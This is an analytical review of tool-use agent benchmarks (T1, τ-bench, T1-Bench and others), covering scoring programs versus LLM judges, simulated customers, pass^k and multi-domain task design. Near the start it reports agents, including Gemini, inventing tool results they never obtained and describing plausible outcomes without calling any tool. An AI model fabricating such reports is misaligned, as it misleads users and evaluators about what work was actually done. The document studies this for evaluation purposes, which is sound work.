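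Gemini's 5.6% might have been much higher with different software. In 94% of its runs, no tool call was executed because the model wrote the call and a final answer together, and Gurram's software ends a run as soon as a final answer appears. But the model often invented the results it reported in these runs, so 63.4% is far too high.

People also did poorly with the reference texts. Three annotators labelled 100 runs and agreed closely with one another, but the validator disagreed with their majority on 18 of the 85 runs it could also score. A check against the tool outputs supported the validator in 16 of the 18 and the annotators in none, with two unclear. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool but had described a plausible result. A single person made this check, and Gurram developed the validator while looking at some of the same data, so the 16 may slightly overstate how well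 the validator did. Agreement among people is weak evidence if none of them can see what the tools returned. The experts in the July 2026 audit could see it, which makes their verdicts more trustworthy.

The validator depends on its references too. In 360 of the 945 tasks it could check, the stored sequence of calls contradicted the request, for example by naming a different product. Gurram therefore derived the correct calls from the requests. Scoring against the stored sequences would have given the models an overall accuracy of 27.5% instead of 46.8%.

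Earlier versions of the paper used text matching and LLM judges, and Gurram withdrew several of their conclusions after rescoring the runs.

### Programs and judges compared

A program gives the same run the same verdict every time, so anyone who has the runs can reproduce the score. It also repeats its mistakes, so the check for "1628" fails every agent that adds up the remaining fares correctly, and more runs won't average that out. Once somebody notices the mistake, a single edit fixes it. An LLM judge's random errors do average out over many runs, at some expense, but a consistent bias does not.

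Judges are better at accepting solutions that nobody foresaw. Mo and colleagues chose one for LiveMCPBench because its data change and its tasks have several valid solutions. How well this works varies a great deal, as measured by Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. The correction matters when most runs pass. The LiveMCPBench judge agreed with the experts on 69.5% of runs. If the judge and the experts each passed about 69% of runs, they would agree on 58% by chance, and κ would be only about 0.28.

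Yin and colleagues report much better agreement for LiveMCP-101. The κ between their judge and human experts was above 0.85 for final results and above 0.78 for the way agents worked (using a version of κ that counts near misses as partial agreement). Gurram tried 17 combinations of judge and prompt and got values from 0.21 to 0.72. Rewording the prompt for a single judge could change κ by as much as 0.39.

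The difference is probably due to the information the judges had. In LiveMCP-101, the judge has a fresh reference output that contains the answer, so it mostly needs to ignore differences in format. Gurram's judges had only a description of the task, and LiveMCPBench's judge generates its own criteria. Reporting κ for a benchmark's own judge and prompt is therefore far more informative than citing a good result from elsewhere.

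Programs can also be made more tolerant. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) repairs a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines. The repaired evaluator treats "true" and 1 as equal, allows for rounding, and ignores row order unless the task specifies it. The repaired version also leaves out 30 columns of expected results because neither a program nor a judge could score them fairly. Pairs of experts agreed on the right interpretation of those columns only 57.8% of the time.

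Checking references before release is another option. For *PluginEval* (2026), three people reviewed 300 of the benchmark's 3,000 cases and found between 96% and 97% of them valid. An error rate of 3% or 4% is small when models fail half the tasks, but it matters more as they improve. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 82% and 94% for Gemini 3 Flash on τ²-bench. In the July 2026 audit, 7% of the τ²-bench retail runs were false negatives. If the same share of Gemini's runs were false negatives, evaluator errors alone could explain all of its failures at the 94% score.

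## Turns, steps and simulated users

The fourth column of T1's table, "multi-turn context planning", has four ticks, for API-Bank, GTA, m&m's and T1 itself. "Multi-turn" can refer to at least three properties of a benchmark:

- The user sends one message, and the agent needs several steps to deal with it.
- The user sends several messages, all of them fixed before the test begins.
- The user sends several messages, and each one depends on what the agent has just written.

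If the traveller to San Jose gives every date at the start and asks for a hotel for no more than $200 a night, the agent can carry out the same three steps in a single turn.

Now the traveller sends a second message with a new hotel budget. The flights and dates still stand, so the agent has to revise only the hotel part of its plan. How it should do this depends on the new figure:

```
"At most $150"  ->  filter_hotels(saved results, max price: $150)
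"Up to $250"    ->  search_hotels(San Jose, 9 May to 12 May, max price: $250)
```

The agent can apply a lower limit by filtering the results it already has, but a higher limit requires a new search because the first one left out everything above $200. Chakraborty and colleagues give a similar example, in which the agent fetches saved flights from New York to Boston and keeps those under $500. A task with a single request doesn't test this kind of revision, however many steps it takes.

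If the second message is fixed in advance, it arrives whatever the agent has done. An agent that found nothing under $200 might sensibly ask whether the traveller could pay more, and the scripted reply would demand something even cheaper. A user who reacts could answer the question, but then no two agents would have quite the same conversation, which is a drawback.

### The ticks in T1's table

Each task in GTA and m&m's starts with one request, and the user sends no further messages. The comparison table in *MM-ToolSandBox* defines a task as single-turn if the user gives the complete goal at the start, and as multi-turn if the agent must go back to the user for missing information or handle a change. It lists GTA as single-turn.

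*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also lists GTA under single-turn tool use, but it lists m&m's under multi-turn, with API-Bank. It describes multi-turn tool use as a setting where agents "autonomously select and sequence tools", which refers to steps rather than turns. Nearly all GTA requests take more than one step, so by that standard GTA belongs with m&m's.

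Perhaps T1's column means steps too. But then ToolBench and TravelPlanner should have ticks, because their tasks also take several calls.

| Benchmark | T1's mark | Several steps | Several user messages | User reacts to the agent |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| API-Bank | ✓ | Yes | Yes | No |
| GTA | ✓ | Yes | No | No |
| m&m's | ✓ | Yes | No | No |
| ToolBench | | Yes | No | No |
| TravelPlanner | | Yes | No | No |
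| T1 | ✓ | Yes | Yes | No |
| τ-bench | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the three properties matches the ticks in the column. If the column means several user messages, as the word "context" suggests, GTA and m&m's should be blank and the other marks are right.

API-Bank's tick is correct on that reading, because its tests are real dialogues. Besides these, the survey counts a larger collection of 1,888 dialogues that cover 2,138 APIs. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) groups API-Bank with the benchmarks that score agents on recorded or annotated conversations. The agent has to use what the user said earlier, but its output cannot change what the user says next.

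### What the agent sees in a scripted conversation

T1's conversations are also scripts. Llama 3.3 70B drafted them from a prompt that specified various kinds of users, including indecisive ones who change their minds. People then edited the drafts, and a program filled in the cities, dates and prices. So T1 contains revisions like the change of budget, but the script fixes when the user makes them.

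In a test of this kind, it matters whether the agent continues from its own earlier answers or from the reference ones, and T1 mixes the two. For each user message, the agent receives the conversation so far and a summary of its saved search results, and it writes code. The saved results come from the agent's own code, but the assistant's replies in the conversation presumably come from the script, since the agent doesn't write any replies to the user.

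How a mistake affects later turns therefore depends on its type. If the agent fails to notice that the travel dates are missing, it loses marks for that turn, but the scripted assistant still asks for the dates and the scripted user supplies them, so the next turn is unaffected. If the agent instead searches for hotels in the wrong city, those hotels stay in its store, and a later filter by price will return some of them.

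With a script, every agent gets the same messages, and a bad early turn doesn't make later ones impossible to score. But scripts can't be used to test whether an agent asks good questions. When both the agent and the reference ask for information, Chakraborty and colleagues measure how similar the two texts are. A clear question in unusual words therefore scores badly, and the test doesn't check whether a user could understand it.

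### A customer who answers back

Sierra released τ-bench in June 2024, with 115 customer-service tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In the original version, GPT-4 played the customer, working from a short description of who the customer is and what they want. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The description adds that she is in debt, sad and very brief. The agent never sees this description, and the simulated customer never sees the agent's tool calls.

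The agent must follow a written policy. The airline's policy, for example, doesn't allow changes to a basic economy booking but does allow cancellation within 24 hours. In one conversation, a customer wants to change such a booking less than a day after making it. The agent explains the rule and offers to cancel and rebook, and the customer decides just to cancel. The tools enforce some rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply others itself, such as how many free bags a passenger gets.

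The shop's 15 tools read and change an invented database with 1,000 orders, and the airline's 13 tools do the same for one with 2,000 reservations. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the final database matches the expected one and that the agent's messages contain the required pieces of text. A run passes only if both checks succeed. In Mei Davis's case, the only change to the database must be the return of the water bottle, and the agent must have mentioned the amounts 54.04 and 41.64.

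As in WorkBench, each task must have exactly one acceptable outcome. Sierra's researchers wrote a description, watched GPT-4 Turbo attempt the task, and reworded the description until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those that rarely or never succeeded, but work on τ-bench Verified later showed that many errors remained. The outcome check can also pass a run that broke the policy, for example if the agent returned an item without asking the customer to confirm.

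The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, passed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. When the researchers removed the policy from the agent's input, GPT-4o's score on the shop tasks fell only from 61% to 57%, so most of its successes there needed only common sense. Its score on the airline tasks fell from 33% to 11%. GPT-3.5 lost about one point on the airline tasks, probably because it hadn't been applying the policy before.

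These scores are now out of date. By May 2026, some models were close to the maximum on τ²-bench, and Keren and colleagues had to generate harder tasks to bring the models' scores down again.

### Succeeding every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent is consistent. Suppose two agents each pass half of their runs. The first solves the same half of the tasks every time, while the second solves every task half of the time. A company could rely on the first agent for the tasks it can do, but it couldn't rely on the second for any of them.

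Sierra measures this with pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent solves a task with probability p and the attempts are independent, that chance is pᵏ. The tester doesn't know p, only that c of n attempts succeeded, and using (c/n)ᵏ overestimates pᵏ on average.

The solution is to consider every possible group of k attempts out of the n. There are C(n, k) such groups, where

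C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!)

and C(c, k) of them contain only successes. Each group is a fair sample of k attempts, so it consists entirely of successes with probability pᵏ. The share of groups that do so is therefore an unbiased estimate of pᵏ:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The older measure pass@k, common in tests of programming, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A group misses this only if all its members come from the n − c failures:

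pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For an example with n = 4, c = 3 and k = 2, let attempts A, B and C succeed and D fail. The six possible pairs are AB, AC, BC, AD, BD and CD. Three of them contain only successes, so pass^2 = 3/6 = 0.5. All six contain at least one success, so pass@2 = 1 − 0/6 = 1. (The simpler estimate for two successes, (3/4)², would have been 0.5625.)

At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall. Pass@k makes sense for programming if automatic tests can identify the attempt that works. It doesn't suit airline customer service, because an airline can't cancel a customer's flight several times and keep the best result.

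On the shop tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell from about 61% to under 25% for pass^8. If the model had had a 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks very reliably and others only occasionally.

The result also depends on what causes attempts to vary. Sierra set the agent's temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1. Most of the variation probably came from the customer, so pass^k in τ-bench largely measures whether an agent can handle the same request in different words. The customer's mistakes also count against the agent.

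### Milestones, and customers with tools of their own

τ-bench looks only at the end of a conversation. ToolSandbox, which also dates from 2024, checks points along the way. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) describes it as having 34 tools, 1,032 scenarios and a simulated user. Some scenarios test state dependencies, where a tool works only if something else is already in place. An agent can't send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off, for instance, so it has to switch the service on first. Others withhold a tool that the task needs, and the agent should recognise that it can't finish. BFCL's multi-turn tasks include similar cases, with a missing function or parameter.

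ToolSandbox scores a run by how closely it matches a set of milestones, which are events that must occur. The score drops to zero if the run matches a "minefield", an event that must not occur. In the San Jose trip, a milestone could be a hotel search with 12 May as the check-out date. An agent that worked out the date without calling `adjust_date` would get full marks. A minefield could be a flight search made before the traveller has given a date, because the agent must have invented the date. But someone has to choose the milestones, and a careless choice would bring back the problems of a strict reference plan.

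ToolSandbox is still difficult for small models. On 207 of its scenarios, Qwen3-8B scored 0.46 and Gemma 4 E4B scored 0.58, before the researchers gave them extra memory.

In Sierra's τ²-bench (2025), simulated customers of a telephone company have tools too. If a customer's mobile data doesn't work because the phone is in airplane mode, the agent has to ask the customer to check the phone and turn airplane mode off, which the simulated customer does by calling a tool. The agent has 13 tools and the customer has 30.

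The tasks combine small faults. For each fault, the developers wrote one function that causes it, one that repairs it and one that tests whether the repair worked. Combining the faults gave 2,285 tasks, from which they chose 114. A program can run the repairs to confirm that each task is solvable, which avoids many of the mistakes that people make when they write expected outcomes by hand.

GPT-4.1 passed 74% of the shop tasks and 56% of the airline tasks, but only 34% of the telephone tasks. To find out why, the researchers removed the customer, gave the agent all the tools and described the problem in a written ticket. Success rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini. They conclude that guiding a user is a major difficulty in itself. But the ticket also included the criteria for success, which a customer might not have mentioned, so better information may explain part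 of the gain. Long tasks were hard with or without a customer. With one, both models' success was close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions, and removing the customer helped less on long tasks than on short ones.

### Losing track

ToolTurns, from November 2026, measures what happens after an agent's first answer. Its 2,620 problems use tools from RapidAPI. The user opens with a vague request, such as asking when "a big game" is taking place, and says that it is a Lakers game in October only if the agent asks. A simulator then writes two follow-up requests based on the conversation so far.

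The best of nine models handled 69.6% of the requests but completed only 39.8% of the conversations without a failure. That gap alone doesn't show that the model lost track of the conversation, because a model with an independent 69.6% chance of success on each request would complete only 0.696³, or 34%, of the conversations.

Better evidence is that all nine models scored lower on both follow-ups than on the opening request. This is surprising because the opening request leaves out necessary details, while the simulator was instructed to write follow-ups that a single operation could solve. But the LLM judge is given only the part of the conversation that belongs to the request it is scoring, so it may mark an answer as unsupported when the agent correctly reuses something it found earlier. The simulator may also have asked for things that the tools couldn't provide. The size of the drop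 is therefore uncertain.

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, success was nearly 20 percentage points lower when the user sent all the images at the start than when they arrived gradually. The researchers attribute this to later requests referring back to images from dozens of tool calls earlier. Scenarios in which the user changed the goal had the highest success rate of any type. The checks in those scenarios cover only what should happen after the change, so the agent can ignore what came before and has less to do. A traveller who switches from San Jose to Boston may therefore be easier to serve than one who changes only the hotel budget, because the agent must still keep the flights and dates when only the budget changes.

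Agents do drop such requirements. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which agents can ask the user for help, reports cases where an agent got a correct answer from the user and then broke a condition of the original task. Other agents asked several questions at once and mixed up the answers. In τ-bench, seven of the 36 GPT-4o failures that the researchers analysed happened because the agent finished only part of a request. One customer wanted to correct the address on all their orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

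### Mistakes by simulated users

A simulated customer who gives the wrong order number, or asks for something that isn't in the instructions, can make a task impossible. Several teams have had people check for this:

| Benchmark | What people checked | Serious errors |
|---|---|:---:|
| τ²-bench, airline (2025) | 100 conversations | 13% |
| τ²-bench, shop (2025) | 50 conversations | 12% |
| τ²-bench, telephone (2025) | 50 conversations | 6% |
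| τ-Knowledge (2026) | 194 conversations | 2% |
| AppWorld-UL (2026) | 312 single replies | 1% |

For τ²-bench and τ-Knowledge, a serious error is one that can prevent even a good agent from succeeding. Counting harmless errors as well, the τ²-bench customers made mistakes in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of shop conversations and 16% of telephone conversations. Sierra attributes the better result for the telephone company to the customer's tools, which limit what the simulator can do and tell it the state of the phone, so that it has less to make up. (A caption in the paper says that this domain had no serious errors, but the table lists three.)

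At a customer error rate of 12%, a perfect agent could pass at most 88% of its runs in the shop. If the errors were spread evenly over the tasks, its pass^8 could be no higher than 0.88⁸, or 36%. Errors by simulated customers can therefore make an agent look less reliable than it is.

The newer figures are much lower. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) had annotators who knew customer service well review 194 conversations message by message, and they found serious errors in four. The figure from *AppWorld-UL* is less reassuring than it looks because it is a percentage of replies, not conversations. If 1.3% of replies are wrong and a conversation has ten of them, about 12% of conversations contain a wrong reply. Users in *AppWorld-UL* may write far fewer than ten, but a rate per reply isn't comparable to a rate per conversation.

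Some developers now test the simulator before they use it. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, compared several open models in the role of the customer, with GPT-5.6 Sol classifying their errors. It chose GLM-5.2, after checking that this model didn't make fewer errors when the agent was also GLM-5.2. Gholami and colleagues instead have a model check each of the simulator's messages before the agent sees it and rewrite it if necessary. People preferred the rewritten message in 63% of 120 pairs.

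*MM-ToolSandBox* excluded all scenarios in which a judge found fault with the simulated user, and the ranking of the agents stayed the same. Serious simulator mistakes may therefore affect the agents' scores more than their ranking.

### Simulated users and real people

A simulator can follow its instructions perfectly and still behave unlike a customer, and an agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks and changed only the customer model. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A nine-point difference between two agents would normally look like a clear win for one of them. In *AppWorld-UL*, an agent based on GPT-5.5 scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5% with GPT-5. The paper calls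 its simulator stable because the standard deviation across all the user models was 2.2 points. That much variation is acceptable if everyone uses the same simulator, but not if one paper's scores come from GPT-4.1 and another's from GPT-5.

Seshadri and colleagues then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rates with simulated users ranged evenly from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, fairly close to the simulated average. The match was much worse at individual levels of difficulty. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five.

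Selection partly explains the first of these differences. A task that fails five times in a row may still have a 10% or 20% chance of success, so it would probably do better in further simulated runs too. Selection can't explain the second difference so easily, because three out of five isn't an extreme result. With only three tasks at each level, though, one unusual task could greatly affect the result.

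The agent also succeeded more often with some groups of people than with others. It completed 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. The difference between the dialects remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. A benchmark with one simulated customer can't reveal such a gap. The simulated results were also further from the real ones for AAVE speakers.

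The largest comparison of human and simulated users is by Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

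Differences in the conversations may explain this. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number together, where a person might write only that they need help with a return. The simulated customers also complained less when something went wrong. An agent rarely has to draw information out of such customers.

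Agents succeeded less often with four models trained specially to imitate users or human conversation than they did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following instructions rather than to greater realism; one model sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. When the researchers instead told GPT-5 mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale.

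However, the people in both studies were acting as customers. A participant who has just read about an imaginary order may forget part of it or mistype a number, whereas real customers know what they bought. This could explain some of the lower success with people, so an agent might do better with real customers than these studies suggest. But real customers can also be angry about their money, which could make them harder to help.

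Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants said yes for 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench scored as failures, and reported failure or only partial success for 33% of the runs it scored as passes. These disagreements show that τ-bench scores don't measure customer satisfaction. Customers aren't the best judges of every task, though, since they would be happy with a refund that the rules forbid.

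Each study tested only one agent with people. The results show that simulated customers can shift an agent's score by ten points or more, but not whether using them changes which agent ranks first. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing this by running every agent on all the tasks with a simulator, then repeating a smaller selection of easy and hard tasks with people.

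## What counts as multi-domain planning

In the last column of T1's table, "multi-domain tool planning", only TravelPlanner and T1 have a tick. ToolBench has none, although its tools cover weather, sport, finance and more, so the column must mean something other than covering many subjects. A benchmark can involve several subjects in at least three ways:

| | What a single task looks like | Example |
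|---|---|---|
| Breadth | It stays within one subject, while other tasks cover other subjects | One task asks for a flight, another for a restaurant |
| Bundling | It covers several subjects, but each part stands alone | A flight to Memphis, and a hotel there for dates that the user gives |
| Composition | A result from one subject feeds a call in another | A restaurant near whichever hotel the search finds |

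A task is a bundle if a separate agent could complete each part using only the user's request, with no contact between the agents. If any agent would need another's result, the task is composed.

By this test, the San Jose trip is a bundle. The traveller gives 9 May as the date for both the flight and the hotel, so the hotel search does not depend on the flight search. The task would be composed if the traveller wanted a room from the night of arrival and the best flight landed after midnight. WorkBench has a composed task outside travel, in which the agent must look up website traffic to decide whether to email a colleague.

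A broad benchmark tests whether an agent can use many kinds of tools. A bundle also tests whether it can keep several requests apart. Only a composed task tests whether it can carry the right value from one subject to the next. In a composed task, a mistake in one part spoils the others. Chakraborty and colleagues probably had composition in mind, since they criticise earlier benchmarks for treating tool use as "a series of isolated atomic actions".

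### TravelPlanner: one domain, four or six

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires agents to produce a complete itinerary, with transport, meals, sights and accommodation. The agent has six search tools, for cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation. Each tool has its own database, and the largest holds 3.8 million flights.

If a domain is a subject area with its own tools and data, TravelPlanner has six. Excluding the city and distance searches, which only help plan other parts of a trip, leaves four, the same four that T1 covers. If travel as a whole counts as one subject, TravelPlanner has one domain. *Trip+* (2026), a newer travel benchmark, seems to treat travel this way, since it describes its 11 tools as "domain-specific" although they cover restaurants, hotels and the weather. T1-Bench's comparison table also lists TravelPlanner as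 having one domain, but lists T1 as having nine.

The number of domains in TravelPlanner depends on how finely domains are divided, so counts are comparable only if the same division applies to every benchmark. T1 and TravelPlanner each have four domains under a fine division and one under a coarse division. T1's table is consistent because it gives both benchmarks a tick for multi-domain planning.

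Whether one call needs the result of another is a test that doesn't depend on how the domains are divided. TravelPlanner's longer trips pass it. A five-day trip visits two cities in a given state and a seven-day trip visits three, and the agent chooses the cities. It has to find out which cities the state has and how to get between them before it can search for hotels in the ones it chooses.

The three-day trips go to a single city, so an agent could search for hotels and restaurants without knowing about flights. The parts share a budget, but once the route is fixed, an agent can get the lowest total by picking the cheapest acceptable flight, room and meals separately. It has to consider them together when it chooses between routes, because a city with cheap flights may have expensive hotels.

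Twenty graduate students wrote one plan for each of the 1,225 requests, taking about 12 minutes per plan. These plans show that each task has a solution, and their costs set the budgets. The evaluator checks the agent's itinerary against rules rather than against these plans. Eight of the rules are common sense, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, and the others are the traveller's own conditions, such as a budget or a room that allows pets.

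Xie and colleagues report three pass rates. The micro pass rate is the share of all conditions that the plans meet. The macro pass rate is the share of plans that meet every condition of a given type. An itinerary that meets nine out of ten conditions of one type gets credit for those nine in the micro rate but counts as a failure in the macro rate. The final pass rate is stricter still, because a plan must satisfy both the common-sense rules and the traveller's conditions.

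In February 2024, GPT-4 had a final pass rate of 0.6%, and the other models had zero. *TriFlow* (2025) reached 91.1% on the 180 validation tasks by having several agents collect information, draft a plan and correct it in up to eight rounds. *AutoRefine* (2026) passed 145 of 180, or 80.6%, but only 60.6% without the reusable skills it had built. TriFlow used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so much of the original difficulty must have been in organising the work. However, the conditions are public, so developers can design a system around them.

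Trip planning in general is still hard for agents. In *TREK* (2026), the best agent, GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of 533 solvable tasks. Its plans contained no invented facts in 94.9% of tasks and were physically possible in 86.3%, but they met all of the traveller's stated and implied needs in only 50.7%. Meeting those needs was the main obstacle, and the number of domains in a task doesn't measure how hard that is.

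### How T1 makes 13,500 dialogues

T1 has four single-domain settings (flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions) and five mixed ones:

- flights and hotels
- hotels and restaurants
- hotels and attractions
- flights, hotels and attractions
- flights, hotels and restaurants

The "nine domains" in the paper are these nine settings, so the number counts combinations as well as subjects.

Each subject has a search tool and a filter tool, which makes eight of the 14 tools. Five more are general tools for saving results to a cache, fetching them again, sorting them, adjusting dates and asking the user for information. Only the last tool, `search_nearest`, is specific to tasks that mix subjects.

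In one sample dialogue, the user wants a hotel with a pool in San Antonio and a Turkish restaurant near it. A simplified plan would be:

```
hotels      = search_hotels(San Antonio, pool: yes, budget: $50)
restaurants = search_restaurants(San Antonio, cuisine: Turkish)
search_nearest(restaurants, to: hotels)
```

This task is composed because its last call needs the results of both searches. In the sample for flights and hotels, the user gives the cities and dates for a trip from Atlanta to Memphis, so neither search needs the other's result. Three of the paper's five mixed samples ask for one place near another. T1 therefore contains both bundles and composed tasks, and its result tables group them together.

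T1's dialogues come from 60 templates for each of the nine settings, with blanks for details such as the city, the price and the cuisine. A program filled in each template 25 times:

9 × 60 × 25 = 13,500 dialogues from 540 templates

The 25 versions of a template are not 25 independent tests, because the conversation takes the same course in all of them. An agent that overlooks a step in the Boston version will probably overlook it in the Denver version too. The usual correction for this kind of repetition is

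n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of dialogues, m is the number made from each template, and ρ is how similar the results are within a template. If they are unrelated, ρ is 0, and if they are always the same, ρ is 1. The effective sample size n_eff is the number of independent dialogues that would give an equally precise score.

T1 reserves 40 templates in each setting for testing, which gives 1,000 test dialogues per setting. For a pass-or-fail measure with a score of 50%, the formula gives:

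| ρ | Effective number of dialogues | Standard error |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 0.1 | 294 | 2.9 points |
| 0.5 | 77 | 5.7 points |
| 1 | 40 | 7.9 points |

ρ can't be calculated from the published averages. It is probably high for tool choice, since all 25 versions need the same tools, and lower for argument values. If ρ is high, a difference of five or even ten points between two settings may be due to which templates each one contains. Comparing two models within one setting is safer because both get the same templates.

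The repetition can show whether an agent handles the same request equally well for different cities and dates. T1 also uses different templates and cities in its training and test sets. But adding another 25 versions of every template would double the number of dialogues and add very little information about new kinds of requests.

### Did mixed tasks make T1 harder?

Chakraborty and colleagues write that Llama 3.1 8B did significantly worse on multi-domain tasks than on single-domain ones. Their results support this on one measure but not on others. The table below gives unweighted averages over the four single-domain and five multi-domain settings. F1 measures how well the tool names match those in the reference plan, and "cache" is the share of turns in which the saved results match the reference exactly.

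| Model | F1, single | F1, mixed | Cache, single | Cache, mixed |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 52.3 | 37.4 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on T1 | 89.5 | 85.3 | 70.4 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.8 | 72.4 | 74.5 | 44.5 |

The untrained 8B model chose tools equally well in both kinds of setting. Its F1 for argument values hardly changed either (32.4 and 31.3), and its code ran about as often (42.9% and 40.9%). Only the saved results were clearly worse. For the 70B model, the claim holds on both measures in the table. (One of its F1 values, 78.29 for hotels and restaurants, doesn't fit the precision and recall printed beside it, which give 75.4. With that value, the mixed average would be 71.9.)

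Even if every template counted only once, the standard error of the difference between the single and mixed settings would be about five points. The 8B model's half-point difference in F1 is therefore negligible, but its 14-point drop on the cache and both of the 70B model's drops are probably real.

The averages also hide a difference by number of subjects. The 8B model's F1 was about equal to or higher than the average for the separate subjects on tasks that combined two subjects, but six to eight points lower on tasks that combined three. Longer combinations may be harder, but this evidence comes from only two settings, and differences between templates could explain the gap.

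Requiring every subject to be right can lower the exact-match score even if the model has no trouble combining subjects. The 70B model's saved results were right in 54% of turns about flights and 75% of turns about hotels. If a turn required both and success in one were independent of success in the other, the model would get both right about 40% of the time (0.54 × 0.75). The actual figure for flights and hotels was 37%. This comparison is rough because many turns involve only one subject.

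For hotels and restaurants, the same calculation gives 68%, but the model reached only 38%. Requests for a restaurant near the hotel may explain the gap. The 8B model also had its worst cache result in this setting, at 10%, despite its best F1. Separately scoring the dialogues that need `search_nearest` would show whether composition caused the problem.

Training on T1 greatly improved the 8B model in both single and mixed settings. After training on dialogues from only 15 templates per setting, its F1 roughly matched the 70B model's in single settings and was 13 points higher in mixed ones. Much of the 70B model's difficulty may therefore have come from lacking examples of when T1's annotators would save a result or filter an old one. Both Llama models date from 2024, so these scores don't show how well agents could handle mixed tasks in late 2026.

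### T1-Bench: 11 subjects and 14 combinations

T1-Bench, from June 2026, is by Capital One, as is T1. Its 25 "domains" are 11 subjects and 14 combinations of them. The subjects range from flights and hotels to bars, desserts and kayak rental. The benchmark's instructions describe the whole as "a travel and hospitality assistant", so a coarse division would again give one domain.

It has 525 task templates and 76 tools, 74 for the domains and two for the cache. Unlike T1's tools, these can also book, change and cancel. Annotators wrote the users' goals and the code for the reference plans, and a reviewer checked both. A simulated user pursues each goal in conversation, usually for at most 25 turns.

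A run passes only if it meets three conditions:

- The agent makes every tool call in the reference plan.
- Those calls include every reference argument value.
- Every reference call's output appears, exactly, among the outputs in the conversation.

These conditions measure only recall, so they don't penalize extra calls. An agent that booked two hotels could pass if one of them was right. But an agent can fail if it reaches the same result with different calls. In one task, the user asks for hotels in Elizabeth, New Jersey, with valet parking, then for those with a spa, then for those with a pool. The reference plan has one search and two filters, so an agent that ran a new search each time could fail even if it showed the user the same hotels.

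Many of the combined tasks are probably bundles of separate single-subject tasks. In one example, a user planning a trip to Denver asks for flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars, then narrows some of the results. The plan has nine calls, and each filter uses an earlier search in the same subject, so the results in one subject don't affect the calls in another.

The parts of a bundle can still affect each other because they share a limit on turns. In another four-subject task, GPT-5.4 nano took a departure from "Washington" to mean Washington State and spent 21 of its 25 turns on failed flight searches. It then found and booked a flight but never got to the hotel, the attractions or the car. It made two of the 13 reference calls.

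*T1-Bench* reports results for 12 models, with three runs per task. These are average pass@3 scores, the share of tasks that a model passed at least once, with equal weight for every setting and model:

| Subjects per task | Settings | Templates | Pass@3 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1 | 11 | 275 | 52% |
| 2 | 6 | 120 | 51% |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 40 | 13% |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 0% |
| 11 | 1 | 5 | 0% |

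The paper attributes the decline to the added complexity of working across subjects. But scores barely change between one subject and two, and most of the decline comes between three and four, where one side of the comparison has only two settings. Tasks that combined flights, hotels and bars averaged 85%, higher than tasks about flights (55%), hotels (47%) or bars (81%) alone. Adding subjects can't have made the work easier, so the tasks must differ in other ways.

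Combining hotels with "food and dining" may explain much of the collapse. Five settings include both subjects. The one with four subjects averaged 7%, and those with two, three, eight and eleven subjects averaged 0%. These five include three of the four settings with at least four subjects. The remaining setting, which combines flights, hotels, cars and attractions, averaged 20%.

Food and dining is also the hardest subject by itself, at about 4%. *T1-Bench* suggests that this is because food and dining has 15 tools, more than any other subject, but tool count can't be the whole explanation. Food with hotels and food with live shows both give the agent 22 tools, yet the first combination averaged 0% and the second 47%.

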